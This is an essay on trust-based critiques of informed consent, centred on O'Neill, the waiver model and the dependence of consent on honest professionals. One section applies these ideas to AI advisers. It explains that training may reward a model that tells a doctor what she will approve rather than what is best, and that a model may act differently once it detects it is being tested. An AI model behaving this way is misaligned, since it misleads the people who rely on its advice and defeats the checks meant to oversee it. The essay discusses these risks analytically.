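# Trust-based critiques of informed consent and what they imply for trusting AI advisers

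## What is informed consent, and how is trust said to matter to it?

Informed consent is permission for an intervention, given voluntarily by a person who is able to decide and has been told what matters about it. Doctors seek it before surgery and other invasive treatment, and researchers seek it before they enrol people in a trial. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without it does wrong, and may face legal action, even if the operation goes well. Philosophers and lawyers usually defend the requirement as a way of respecting the patient's autonomy. Other writers connect it with trust, though they disagree about how the two are related.

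### The requirement and its parts

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the bioethicist Nir Eyal says, roughly, that no one may intervene in the body or private sphere of an adult who has the capacity to decide without her sufficiently informed and voluntary consent. This holds at least when the intervention is more than trivial and no third party is in severe jeopardy. The intervention is impermissible even if her doctors recommend it, it would do her good, or she agreed to it last week but has since changed her mind.

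A woman whose surgeon proposes to remove her gallbladder can give informed consent only if she has capacity, meaning the ability to make this decision. If she is unconscious or has severe dementia, the decision follows an advance directive or is made by someone who speaks for her. The surgeon owes her disclosure of what the operation involves, its risks and the alternatives. She must also understand what she is told, which disclosure does not guarantee. Participants in drug trials, for instance, often don't understand that they may receive a placebo, or that the trial is meant to produce knowledge and not to treat them. Finally, her agreement must be voluntary. It would not be voluntary if she were threatened or, on the usual view, if she had a well-founded fear that her care would suffer if she refused.

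The result is a strange distribution of power, in which one person with no medical training can veto any number of specialists on a matter within their expertise. Plato thought that a sick man should go to the physician, just as those who need governing should go to those able to govern. For most of the history of medicine, doctors would have agreed with him.

### From research into ordinary treatment

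American courts required consent, though not yet informed consent, well before there were international rules for research. *A Modern History of Informed Consent and the Role of Key Information* (Bazzano, Durant and Brantley, 2021) begins with two cases from 1905. In one, Anna Mohr had agreed to surgery on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon decided to operate on her left ear instead, and her hearing got worse. The Supreme Court of Minnesota held that he should have asked her first. In 1914 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote, in *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital*, that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. These rulings depended mostly on whether the patient had agreed, and much less on what she knew at the time.

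The demand for knowledge came from the trial of Nazi doctors. In August 1947 an American military court at Nuremberg gave judgment on 23 defendants, most of them physicians, over experiments on concentration camp inmates. The judgment included ten rules for experiments on people, published in the trial record and known as *The Nuremberg Code* (1949). The first rule says that a subject must have legal capacity, be free from force, fraud, deceit and duress, and have enough "knowledge and comprehension" to reach an enlightened decision. The experimenter must therefore tell him the purpose, methods and foreseeable hazards of the experiment. This rule contains all four parts of the modern requirement. No country ever adopted the Code as law, as *Evolution of informed consent in research* points out, but it greatly influenced later rules. In the United States, public anger in 1972 over the Tuskegee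 study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated, led to a national commission. Its Belmont Report of 1979 asked for information, comprehension and voluntariness in research.

The phrase "informed consent" seems to have entered the law of medical treatment through a lawsuit against doctors at Stanford. In January 1954 Martin Salgo, a shipping clerk, lost the use of his legs after the doctors injected dye into his aorta for an X-ray study. He sued, alleging among other things that nobody had warned him and that the doctors had experimented on him, and a jury awarded him $250,000. On appeal in 1957, Judge Absalom Bray threw out the award because the jury had been given a faulty instruction about negligence. In remarks that were not part of the ruling, he added that a doctor has some discretion in what to tell an anxious patient, consistent with disclosing the facts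 necessary to an informed consent. *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy* (Raper, 2025) traces this wording to a brief from the American College of Surgeons.

Later courts disagreed about how much a doctor must disclose. In *Natanson v. Kline*, the court required what a reasonable practitioner would disclose. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington instead required what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know. Few judges have accepted a third standard, under which the doctor should disclose whatever the particular patient would find important, because they worry that it requires doctors to know what they can't know about a patient's thinking.

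In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) describes consent as a rule for research that only later came to be seen as central to the clinic. That is a fair summary of the ethics, but less so of the law, where a separate line of cases on treatment goes back to the Mohr case. The two settings still differ in how consent is reviewed. Silverman complains in *The myth of informed consent* that in daily practice anyone who reviews a patient's consent does so only afterwards, whereas American research funding usually depends on a review of the consent procedure.

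### The defence from autonomy

The simplest reason for giving patients a veto is that it protects them. People tend to know their own interests and to care about them more than a busy doctor does. But this reason doesn't justify the consent requirement in the cases where it matters most. For example, doctors must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion even when the patient may die without it.

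From the 1970s, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp, James Childress and others offered a different justification for informed consent, which became the standard one. They argued that a competent adult is entitled to run her own life according to her own judgment, and that treating her without her agreement overrides that entitlement whether or not the treatment benefits her. Beauchamp and Childress compare the autonomous individual to an independent government that sets its own policies. Autonomy in this sense is a person's independence in deciding and acting. Disclosure and understanding let her choose with a grasp of what she is choosing, and voluntariness keeps other people from controlling the choice. O'Neill, among others, doubts that consent secures this kind of autonomy. A less familiar view, held by some of these critics, is that trust explains why consent matters at least as well as autonomy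 does.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way. The gallbladder patient relies on both the ventilator that will breathe for her and the anaesthetist. If the ventilator fails through a hidden fault, she has suffered a misfortune, but if the anaesthetist wanders off mid-operation to take a private call, he has let her down and she can resent it. Most philosophers take this difference in how she can fittingly react as a mark of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as reliance plus some further factor, which some philosophers identify as a belief in the other person's good will and others as a view of what that person has committed to do.

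Trust is the patient's attitude, while trustworthiness is a quality of the anaesthetist. For O'Neill, trustworthiness consists chiefly in honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. Either can exist without the other. A patient may be too frightened to trust an excellent anaesthetist, or may trust one who has been drinking. This second patient's trust may be reasonable, if the anaesthetist has good references and hides the drinking well, but it is still misplaced. Trust is also limited in scope, because a patient can trust an anaesthetist to keep her safely asleep without trusting him to manage her savings.

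The patient in the example signs the consent form while she is awake, but the operation happens while she is unconscious and can't check what is being done. Her signature determines what the surgical team may do to her, but it can't ensure that they do it carefully or that they do nothing else.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Some people hold that informed consent replaces naive trust in doctors. On this view, patients once did as they were told because they had no alternative and couldn't tell a good doctor from a bad one, whereas now they hear the facts and decide. O'Neill reports that early writers on medical ethics shared this view and compared the old-fashioned patient to a child who must trust its parents blindly. The physician and law professor Jay Katz (1984) comes close to it in criticising a "one-way trust" that encouraged patients to hand over their autonomy, but he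 still wanted patients to trust their doctors. Johnson explains in a review of *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient* that Katz objected to the lack of conversation between doctors and patients, which bred distrust on both sides. Probably few people would defend the replacement view without qualification. Its better advocates reject blind trust, and think that a patient who understands the proposal and is free to refuse it can trust on better grounds.

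A different argument is that consent protects the trust medicine needs. Eyal (2012), in *Using informed consent to save trust*, calls this the trust-promotion argument. It holds that people must trust doctors and medical institutions if they are to seek advice, follow it and take part in research, so it is usually wrong to put that trust at risk. Coercion, deception and other breaches of informed consent put it at risk, so the consent requirement is justified. Eyal finds versions of the argument in O'Neill, Torbjörn Tännsjö, Jennifer Jackson, Sissela Bok, and Nancy Kass and her colleagues. Bok's example is a patient who discovers that her doctor has been giving her a placebo and calling it a drug. She may lose confidence in doctors generally, and in real medicines that she will need later. Jackson adds that the next doctor has to deal with the lost trust. Eyal does not think the argument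 can support everything people ordinarily believe about consent.

The remaining view, which is O'Neill's own, is that consent makes an action legitimate only where professionals and institutions already deserve trust. She developed it in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), where she worried about databases so complex that nobody could grasp what they were agreeing to. She wrote that requests for consent without "a trustworthy background" may be "ethically bogus and legitimate nothing". By such a background she means honest professionals, working institutions and checks that ordinary people can use.

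These claims are easy to confuse because each links consent to trust, but they have different implications when a hospital is dishonest. Suppose the gallbladder surgeon has an alarming record of complications and the hospital has concealed it. The patient reads an accurate-looking form, asks sensible questions and signs. If consent replaces trust, it should protect her from trusting naively, but everything she knows about the risk came from the people who were hiding it. If the point of consent is to maintain public trust, the procedure works about as well here as in an honest hospital, at least until a newspaper publishes the figures. On O'Neill's view, her signature does little or nothing to justify the operation.

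A defender of the replacement view could correctly reply that the patient was deceived, so her consent was never informed. O'Neill would agree. But nothing on the form or in the conversation could have shown her the deception. Whether her consent was real depended on the other side's honesty, which consent was meant to let her stop relying on.

The claims that consent protects trust and that it needs trustworthiness are compatible, and O'Neill accepts a version of each. Trust is an attitude among the public, while trustworthiness is a property of hospitals and the people in them. A clear and honest consent procedure in a decent hospital may well give patients reason to trust it. *Some limits of informed consent* says such a procedure would offer reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient, because she can ask for more information when she wants it and can withdraw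 her agreement where withdrawal is still possible.

### AI advisers and the uncertainty of their values

The literature on informed consent has begun to include AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of a patient who refuses a treatment that a highly reliable algorithm or language model predicts she will be glad to have had. In that case, the prediction is a reason to overrule her. More commonly, a person has the final say. An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends decisions or plans to a person who must approve or reject them. It might recommend a drug dose to a doctor, a budget to a manager, or a change in a company's software to the engineer in charge. Like the patient, this person often knows less about the decision than the party proposing it, and has to work from a description of the proposal.

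The adviser's values, meaning the aims and priorities that its behaviour shows across situations, can be hard to know because of how developers make these systems. Many AI advisers run on large language models. A developer first adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. Further training then makes some outputs more likely and others less so, depending on how human raters, other models or automatic checks score them. Developers may also write down principles and train the model towards them, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. Training changes the parameters in whatever way improves the score, and the parameters contain no readable rule, such as one putting the patient's health above the hospital's costs, that an inspector could check and correct.

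People have to infer a model's values largely from its behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit more than one set of values. Suppose one medical adviser recommends the treatment that is best for the patient, and another recommends the treatment that the supervising doctor is most likely to approve. As long as the doctor can recognise the best treatment, both give the same advice, and training that rewards approval rewards them equally. Their advice differs when the doctor's own judgement fails, which is when she most needs advice. Asking the model what it values is not enough, because its answer is a product of the same training. Testing helps, but tests cover a limited number of situations, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently outside it. Researchers can also examine a model's inner workings, but this does not yet give them a complete and reliable account of its aims.

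Nobody can learn a surgeon's values by examining her brain either. Patients can still trust her because they know a good deal about human beings in general, and because medical schools, licensing boards and courts train surgeons and hold them to account. If O'Neill is right, this background gives a patient's signature its force. What would have to be true of an AI adviser, and of the people and institutions around it, before anyone could justifiably trust its advice, or before a person's approval of that advice would justify acting on it?

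## Does informed consent secure a patient's autonomy?

The standard defence of informed consent is that it respects the patient's autonomy. *Moving from 'fully' to 'appropriately' informed consent in genomics* (2022) notes that medical ethicists often treat this as a truism, although they don't agree on what justifies the requirement. O'Neill argues against this defence in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, though she thinks doctors should still ask for consent for a different reason.

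O'Neill took up the subject because she was puzzled that the public seemed to trust doctors and scientists less, even though patients had gained rights, information and ways to complain over several decades. She asked whether these changes were connected, and in particular whether the kind of autonomy that medical ethicists prize leaves much room for trust.

### Independence and its merits

The word "autonomy" has many meanings. O'Neill borrows a list from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who found that writers had equated it with liberty, dignity, integrity, independence, self-knowledge, freedom from obligation and several other things. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) adds privacy and choosing one's own moral position. A person can have some of these without the others. A monk who has vowed obedience, for example, may have integrity and self-knowledge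 but has given up much of his liberty, so anyone who wants to respect his autonomy has to decide which of these to respect. Dworkin thought that writers at least agreed that autonomy is a feature of persons and a good thing to have. O'Neill doubts even that, because some feminists and communitarians question whether it is always good, and Kant applied the word to principles and to the will but never to persons.

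Medical ethicists use "autonomy" more uniformly, mostly to mean independence, which O'Neill calls individual autonomy. This is always independence from something or someone, so a person can have a lot of it at work and very little in hospital. O'Neill suspects that the idea owes at least as much to psychology after the Second World War as to Kant or John Stuart Mill, whom bioethicists tend to credit. Psychologists at that time wanted to know why some people had resisted evil and others had gone along with it. Independence looks admirable compared with the obedience of some volunteers in Stanley Milgram's experiments, who gave what they believed were painful electric shocks simply because the experimenter told them to.

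Whether an independent person is admirable depends on what she does. O'Neill gives the example of the Athenian general Alcibiades, who was extremely independent and betrayed everyone who trusted him. Her other example is one of her own students, who joined a group of men in streaking across Broadway and said she felt she had finally proved that she was autonomous. O'Neill grants that the student may have shown independence from her parents or from convention, though perhaps not from the men whose idea it was.

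A defender of autonomy can accept both examples. People have a right to free speech even though much of what they say isn't worth hearing, and they might likewise have a right to decide for themselves even though many of their decisions are bad. But the examples show that this right can't rest on the value of independence alone, because that value varies.

Some defenders reply that they mean more by autonomy than independence. *Principlism, medical individualism, and health promotion in resource-poor countries* summarises the view of Raanan Gillon, a British doctor and ethicist, who defines autonomy as deliberated self-rule, which means thinking for oneself about how to live and then acting on the result. Walker (2008), in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, shares much of O'Neill's complaint. She argues that the usual notion of autonomy misidentifies which choices are autonomous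 and gives no grounds for respecting them, but she wants to replace it with a better one. Richer definitions deal with the case of the student, who may not have deliberated much, but work less well for Alcibiades, who deliberated a great deal. They also make it harder to claim that consent secures autonomy, since a signature is poor evidence that the patient has thought about how to live.

### What patients are free to do

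O'Neill argues that what people call patient autonomy is, in practice, a right to refuse treatment. A doctor makes a diagnosis, decides which treatments are worth offering and describes them. The patient can accept one of them or go without, but she can't insist on something else. O'Neill thinks the right to refuse is valuable because it protects patients from forced treatment, but a patient can use it without any independent reflection. The right can also benefit the hospital, which may answer a later complaint by citing the old legal maxim that a willing person suffers no wrong.

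Uniacke (2013), in *Respect for Autonomy in Medical Ethics*, discusses a British case in which this limit mattered. Oliver Burke had a degenerative brain disease that would eventually leave him fully conscious but unable to speak, swallow or communicate. He wanted artificial nutrition and hydration to continue at that stage, and feared that his doctors would stop it. If he had wanted to refuse it, he could have done so in advance, and they would have had to obey. But guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, left the decision whether to continue it to the doctor in charge, who only had to take his views into account.

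In 2004 the High Court ruled that Burke's wish to keep receiving food and water could have the same force as a refusal. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision the next year. It held that a patient may choose among the treatments his doctor considers clinically indicated, for bad reasons or none, but that the doctor has no legal duty to provide anything else. The judges assured Burke that a doctor who deliberately ended a competent patient's life by withdrawing food and water against his wishes would be guilty of murder. Uniacke finds this unconvincing, because the guidance allowed withdrawal where feeding had become too burdensome, and the law would not treat a doctor who withdrew it for that reason as deliberately ending a life. Burke could therefore refuse treatment, but he could only request the continued feeding that mattered most to him.

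O'Neill's most direct argument, in *Some limits of informed consent*, is that when patients do have a choice, consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices just as much as self-assertive and reflective ones. A man might agree to surgery because his family has always done what doctors say. The hospital owes him the same explanation, and the same right to refuse, as it owes the most independent patient on the ward. If the aim were to secure independence of mind, the hospital would have reason to take less notice of him. She concludes that if informed consent matters, it can't be because it secures some form of individual autonomy, "however conceived".

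### Principled autonomy

In *Autonomy: The Emperor's New Clothes* (2003), O'Neill keeps the word "autonomy" but goes back to Kant for its meaning. For Kant, a principle of action is autonomous only if it has the form of a law and everyone could adopt it. O'Neill calls this principled autonomy. It is a feature of principles rather than people, so nobody has more or less of it than anyone else. A person can only act, or fail to act, on principles that have it.

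A doctor whose principle is to make false promises whenever they are useful can succeed only because most other people don't share that principle. If everyone adopted it, people would soon stop believing promises, and nobody could deceive anyone by making one. O'Neill thinks that a principle of coercion also fails, since victims of coercion lose the freedom to act on principles of their own. From these failures she derives general duties not to deceive or coerce. In medicine these duties fall on doctors and researchers, and they hold whether the patient is bold or timid.

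On this account, consent serves only to assure the patient that nobody has deceived or coerced her. O'Neill compares medical consent with buying a train ticket or taking clothes to the cleaner's, where both sides must know the essentials and take part willingly, but nobody asks whether the customer's choice expresses her deepest values. She also denies that consent is enough to make an action right, calling it "one tip of the ethical iceberg". Even if a patient has agreed to an operation, it may be wrong to perform it without a medical purpose or without being qualified.

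Critics have objected more to the Kantian foundation than to this modest account of consent. Alan Thomas, who reviewed the book, liked much of it but pointed out that O'Neill herself calls her treatment of Kant a "freehand sketch", and he doubted that Kant's views could fully support the two duties. The philosopher James Wilson goes further and argues that the wrongness of coercion does not follow from principled autonomy. Lying undermines itself if everyone does it, because lies need people who believe them, but threats still work when everyone makes them. Everyone could adopt the principle of bullying weaker people when it pays. Those being bullied could not act on the principle at the time, but they could still hold it and act on it when they met someone weaker.

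I think the gap is real but doesn't much weaken what O'Neill says about consent, because hardly anyone from any philosophical school thinks doctors may lie to or threaten patients.

O'Neill leaves the theory aside in *Some limits of informed consent* and relies only on the duties, so doctors can follow her practical advice without settling the matter. Stirrat and Gill (2005), in *Autonomy in medical ethics after O'Neill*, recommend a "principled version of patient autonomy", which involves giving patients enough understandable information and the space to choose. This guidance is sensible, but it again treats autonomy as something that belongs to the patient, which O'Neill's principled autonomy does not.

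### Consent as a waiver

O'Neill and the philosopher Neil Manson later argued in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that when a patient consents, she waives a duty that others would otherwise owe her. That is, she sets the duty aside for a particular purpose.

If the woman whose surgeon proposes to remove her gallbladder had not consented, cutting open her abdomen would ordinarily be a serious assault, even if a surgeon did it. When she consents, she releases only the surgical team, and only from the duty not to cut her, as far as this operation requires. They still have to operate competently, keep her records confidential and tell her the truth about how it went. If the surgeon also sterilises her while she is asleep, her signature is no defence, because she never waived his duty not to do that.

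The law makes a similar distinction. *Evaluating the quality of informed consent and contemporary clinical practices* explains that courts protect a patient's bodily integrity through the law of assault and battery, and her well-being through the law of professional negligence, but don't enforce a right to autonomy as such. When she consents to an incision, she waives her protection against battery for that incision only. She is still protected against negligence, so a surgeon who carelessly cuts her bile duct can't use the consent form as a defense.

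An incision can be permissible without a waiver. If the patient arrived unconscious, nobody could ask her for one, but English doctors could still lawfully operate. *Contentment is not consent* notes that a best-interests decision under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes lawful what would otherwise be a battery. Most people also think there are some duties a patient can't waive, such as the duty not to kill her while she is happy and healthy.

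Manson and O'Neill use the idea to argue against uniform standards. Taking a pulse and opening a chest both involve touching the patient, but the duties at stake are so different that it makes little sense to ask for the same kind of consent for both. They think current rules require more and more detail and leave doctors to choose between standards they can't meet and "systematic hypocrisy". They hope for early reform of the "juggernaut of informed consent requirements".

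Manson and O'Neill also object to the usual picture of informing, in which a doctor simply transfers facts from her mind to the patient's. If a surgeon accurately recited every risk of gallbladder surgery in technical language to a frightened woman who took in none of it, they would say he hadn't informed her. They see informing as something two people do together, and it has norms. The speaker has to suit what he says to his listener, who may doubt it, misunderstand it or draw her own conclusions. *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), a review of their book, calls this an important contribution but criticises the book for having almost no case studies to show how it would work in practice.

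Bullock (2010) argues in *Informed consent as waiver* that Manson and O'Neill's waiver model fails by the standards they set for its rival, the disclosure model. They reject the disclosure model partly because hospitals can rarely meet its requirements, but their own account of communication is so intricate that doctors would struggle to meet it too. This objection seems partly right. A surgeon with ten minutes can finish reading out a list but may never be sure that he has communicated well. However, the waiver model requires less when less is at stake, so it wouldn't impose the whole burden every time a nurse takes a pulse. The difficulty remains for major surgery, where good communication is hardest and matters most.

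### Who may waive the duty?

Bullock's more serious objection is that the model implicitly depends on respect for patient autonomy, the principle that Manson and O'Neill dismiss as an empty justification. The gallbladder patient can waive the surgeon's duty not to cut her. Neither her husband nor a committee of excellent doctors can waive it for her while she is able to decide. Manson and O'Neill can reply that the surgeon owes the duty to her, so only she can release him. But that doesn't explain why her decision should be final even when the doctors know better and refusing will kill her. The obvious answer is that she has authority over her own body, which seems very close to an appeal to autonomy.

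This authority doesn't come from the duties not to deceive or coerce. As far as the story goes, the surgeon who operated on Anna Mohr's left ear while she was under anaesthetic neither lied to her nor threatened her. He still wronged her by doing something only she could permit. O'Neill could call this coercion, since he imposed the operation on her. But if every unauthorised touch counts as coercion, the idea of coercion depends on the patient's authority over her body and so can't explain it.

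Nudges raise a related problem. A nudge steers someone's choice without forbidding any option or making it much more burdensome, and it need not involve a lie. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* (2021) describes a fictional clinical investigator, Carl, who nudges Alan in a way that sabotages his decision-making. It argues that Carl wrongs Alan and that Alan's consent is probably invalid as a result. O'Neill could add manipulation to her list of wrongs and keep the rest of her view, but she would then need to explain why manipulation is wrong. The article's explanation is that investigators have a professional duty to respect people's autonomy in medical decisions.

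Wilson's own proposal fits these cases well. He agrees with O'Neill that autonomous choices don't deserve respect simply for being autonomous, and that consent procedures don't exist to honour them. But he thinks medical ethicists should rethink respect for autonomy rather than abandon it, basing it on respect for persons as ends in themselves and on the liberal commitment to let people make certain kinds of decision for themselves. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, call something similar personal sovereignty. A sovereign patient has the right to refuse a treatment that would benefit her or join a study that won't, even if her decision is foolish.

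If autonomy means authority of this kind, O'Neill's argument from timid choices is unconvincing. Electoral officials count a vote cast out of habit the same as a considered one, but this doesn't show that voting has nothing to do with self-government. Similarly, a hospital can protect a timid patient's choice because it is his to make, whatever sort of person he is. O'Neill therefore claims too much when she writes "however conceived".

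Manson and O'Neill can avoid relying on sovereignty by appealing to the patient's interests instead. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (2024) bases what people can consent to on which powers of consent it is in their interests to have. An adult may be better off with the power to refuse surgery even if she sometimes uses it badly. So the waiver model needs some account of why the power to waive belongs to the patient, but that account doesn't strictly have to be a principle of autonomy.

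### Does valid consent presuppose an autonomous choice?

Faden and Beauchamp anticipated part of this dispute by distinguishing autonomous persons from autonomous actions and basing their theory of consent on actions. In their theory, a person acts autonomously if she acts intentionally, with understanding and without others controlling her, and the action need only be substantially autonomous. A timid man who understands his operation and agrees to it without pressure acts autonomously by this test. O'Neill contrasts the characters of timid and self-assertive patients, which doesn't affect a theory based on actions.

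They also separate two senses of "informed consent". The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a patient intentionally and with understanding authorises her doctor to do something. The second is effective consent, which satisfies the rules of a court or hospital. Either can occur without the other. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old may autonomously authorise an operation where the law doesn't recognise her consent, and a bewildered adult may sign a form that satisfies all the rules. Epstein argues, against the usual view, that effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation. If so, O'Neill can't keep consent as a modest form of permission while setting the patient's autonomy aside.

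English law gives Epstein some support. *Contentment is not consent* argues that capacity is part of what consent is, not a further condition it must meet. The Sexual Offences Act 2003, for instance, defines consent as agreement by choice, made with the freedom and capacity to choose. A person who can't understand or weigh the relevant information has therefore given no consent at all, rather than a defective one. But this shows only that consent requires a capable person who chooses freely, which O'Neill accepts, and not that it requires independence of mind.

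How much the patient has to understand is less clear. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that she must understand what she is authorising. In the Oxford seminar *Waiver or Understanding*, Gopal Sreenivasan argues that her consent can be valid even if she has not understood the standard disclosure. These claims may be compatible, because a patient who tells her surgeon to skip the list of complications and remove her gallbladder knows what she is authorising, though not everything that might go wrong. O'Neill would allow this, provided the patient could have the list whenever she asked.

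*Informed consent, autonomy, false beliefs and ignorance* (2024) argues that a person can be fully autonomous with respect to a decision she bases on a false belief, but that consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does. Suppose a laboratory mixes up two samples and a healthy man agrees to chemotherapy as a result. Nobody has taken control of his decision, yet it would be odd to say that he gave informed consent to what the doctors did.

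O'Neill has a good answer to Epstein, and to Faden and Beauchamp, if autonomy means only capacity, understanding and freedom from control. These are the conditions of informed consent, so justifying consent by saying that it secures autonomy in this sense is circular. Wilson avoids this circularity because he appeals to the patient's authority to decide rather than to a quality of her decision.

### Patients who want more than a veto

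Uniacke accepts O'Neill's description of what consent procedures secure but thinks it leaves out much of what good doctors do. She distinguishes two kinds of respect. Compliance respect means doing what a person wants because they want it, whatever one thinks of their reasons. Consideration respect means giving their wishes weight in one's own decision. On the prevailing view, doctors owe compliance respect to refusals but only consideration respect to requests.

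One of Uniacke's examples is Ms D, a woman in her thirties with severe endometriosis. Her doctor recommends a hysterectomy and thinks her chances of conceiving are negligible, but Ms D still hopes to conceive and asks for drugs and more limited surgery instead. The doctor has to accept her refusal of the hysterectomy. But the treatment she has chosen requires further decisions about how long to continue the drugs and when to stop operating. Uniacke argues that in making these decisions the doctor should give weight to Ms D's reasons because they are hers, whether or not the doctor shares them. Neither a ban on lying nor a ban on threats would require the doctor to do this.

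O'Neill could agree that a good doctor does this and still deny that it has much to do with consent, since a surgeon might obtain flawless consent from Ms D without taking any interest in her hopes. *Organoid biobanking, autonomy and the limits of consent* (2022) starts from autonomy and reaches a similar view, that respecting autonomy requires more than informed consent, which mainly protects people from particular wrongs. Patients may well want that broader respect for their autonomy. In *Patients' perceived purpose of clinical informed consent* (2014), those surveyed preferred the idea that consent enables them to decide for themselves to the idea that it obtains their honest permission. This suggests that many would find O'Neill's account of consent's purpose disappointing, but it doesn't refute her, because a procedure can fail to provide what people want from it.

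Relational theorists of autonomy, many of them feminists, reject O'Neill's definition of an autonomous person as one who stands apart from others. People learn to make their own decisions from parents, teachers and friends, and often go on needing support to do it, so autonomy may depend on trust rather than compete with it. On this view, Alcibiades is a poor model of an autonomous person, and the tension between autonomy and trust comes largely from O'Neill's choice of definition. She would answer that medical ethicists use this definition.

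The relational view makes it harder, if anything, to believe that consent secures autonomy. *Safeguarding Vulnerable Autonomy* (2021) looks at English cases about adults who have mental capacity but may be under pressure from people around them. Courts can step in to protect such a person because she may be unable to make a genuine decision. The article argues that the standard model of consent then excludes her, because it requires a voluntary choice and a judge has already questioned whether her choices are voluntary. The model also doesn't help her make a voluntary choice. A consent form can't end an oppressive marriage or provide an independent friend. Doctors would also need to be careful about whose choices they discounted because of such pressures. A BMJ blog post argues that there is no clear way to tell preferences shaped by injustice from ordinary autonomous ones.

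O'Neill is right that a consent procedure doesn't make patients independent or reflective, and that it gives them a veto over treatment more than control of it. Her claim that it guards against deception and coercion also holds, whether or not one accepts her Kantian argument for it. But preventing deception and coercion doesn't explain why Mohr's surgeon needed her permission to touch her other ear. That is hard to explain without the idea that the decision was hers, which is probably what many defenders of autonomy meant by the term.

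## Why would consent need a trustworthy background?

Even if the decision about an operation belongs to the patient, she has to base it on a description. The gallbladder patient has a few minutes of the surgeon's explanation, a leaflet and a form. O'Neill built her argument about trust on patients' reliance on such descriptions, first in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) and again in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003).

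### Agreeing to a description

Philosophers class consent as a propositional attitude, like believing, hoping and wanting. Such attitudes are held towards a proposition, which is roughly what a whole sentence states. They don't carry over automatically from one description of a thing to another. A man who doesn't recognise his surgeon ahead of him in a supermarket queue may believe that the woman ahead of him is in a hurry without believing that his surgeon is in a hurry. Philosophers call this referential opacity, and O'Neill refers her readers to W. V. Quine's 1953 discussion of it.

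O'Neill argues that consent is opaque in the same way, so agreeing to a proposal doesn't automatically mean agreeing to its implications, effects or finer details. If the gallbladder patient agrees to keyhole surgery without knowing that it involves pumping gas into her abdomen, she hasn't agreed to the gas. Nor has she agreed to the diarrhoea that some people get after losing a gallbladder, or to a trainee holding the camera, if nobody mentioned them.

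O'Neill gives the example of a woman who consents to a genetic test for an inherited disease without being told, or without understanding, what a positive result would mean. O'Neill says the woman has not consented to receiving the bad news. O'Neill thought counselling beforehand would solve only part of the problem, and that regulators would struggle to require it once people could buy tests online. The news may also concern someone else. If a young man tests positive for Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disease, his result can establish that a parent who is still healthy, and who may have chosen not to find out, will get it too.

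Some people try to fill these gaps with implied consent, which they infer when a patient doesn't object. O'Neill thinks this is far too generous. A patient may keep quiet because she hasn't noticed what is happening, because she is exhausted, or because she is afraid of what might happen if she objected. If her silence counted as consent, she would have consented to everything she hadn't refused. O'Neill concludes that people properly consent to rather little, so appealing to their consent can't justify very much.

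### Telling the patient more

A fuller description would not solve this problem, because no form could cover everything and the patient would stop taking in the details long before the surgeon ran out of them. People have limited time and attention even when they are well. When they are ill, they are often also frightened and surrounded by people who know more than they do and whom they don't want to offend. In the discussion that followed her 2003 paper, O'Neill said it would be wrong to make patients deal with a form as complicated as a mortgage application at such a time.

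O'Neill thinks informed consent has become harder because people are asked to agree to more things, and more complicated ones, than they used to be. Even people with scientific training struggle with this, and she doesn't put the problem down to public ignorance of science or to scientists who explain themselves badly. Safeguards can make it worse. O'Neill repeats an estimate that 52 people in an average British hospital may legitimately look at a patient's file, though she doubts that the figure is accurate. If the hospital responds with new rules about who can see what, a patient who wants to give fully informed consent has to understand the rules as well as the file.

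O'Neill expected genetics to push this much further. Drug companies were already looking forward to cheap tests for many genes at once, which would let doctors match medicines to patients. Few people could interpret a complete profile of their genes, let alone decide which parts their insurer, their employer and the police should see.

A short description of a procedure leaves out things the patient would have objected to, and a long one is too much for her to take in. Someone has to choose what to include, usually someone other than the patient.

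### The dependence argument

O'Neill's case for a trustworthy background comes down to the following argument, although the numbering is not hers:

1. A patient consents to a proposal as someone has described it to her, and her consent does not extend to what she doesn't know about it.
2. The professional supplies the description and decides what to leave out.
3. The patient cannot check most of it.
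4. If the description is false or misleading about something that matters, her agreement does not justify what the professional does.
5. So whether her agreement justifies anything depends on the professional's honesty and competence.

The third premise separates medicine from most shopping. Consent is just as opaque at the dry-cleaner's, but the customer can look at his coat when it comes back. The gallbladder patient can't tell from her scars whether she needed the operation, or whether the surgeon's record was as good as he claimed. She could get a second opinion, but then she would be depending on the second surgeon.

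Competence matters too, because a sincere surgeon who misreads a scan still gives the patient a false description. In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, O'Neill describes modern patients as facing teams of strangers who work for institutions that most patients can't see inside. The surgeon relies on a radiologist, a laboratory and whoever compiles the hospital's statistics, so he may be honest and still pass on somebody else's error. This is why O'Neill asks for trustworthy institutions as well as trustworthy doctors.

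There is a gap between the fourth premise and the conclusion. Suppose a habitual liar tells the gallbladder patient the truth because it suits him. The description is accurate and nobody has deceived her. The premises show that her consent needs a true description, not that a trustworthy person must give it. O'Neill has a further requirement that would close the gap. She says that patients give genuine consent only if nobody has deceived or coerced them and they can judge that nobody has. The liar's patient meets the first condition, but she can't judge that she does.

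This standard is demanding, and it is not obvious that a dishonest surgeon wrongs his patient by operating if everything he told her was true. But a weaker conclusion is enough for most purposes. When professionals are dishonest or incompetent, whether a patient's agreement justifies the operation depends partly on luck, and neither she nor anyone who later reads her consent form can tell whether it did.

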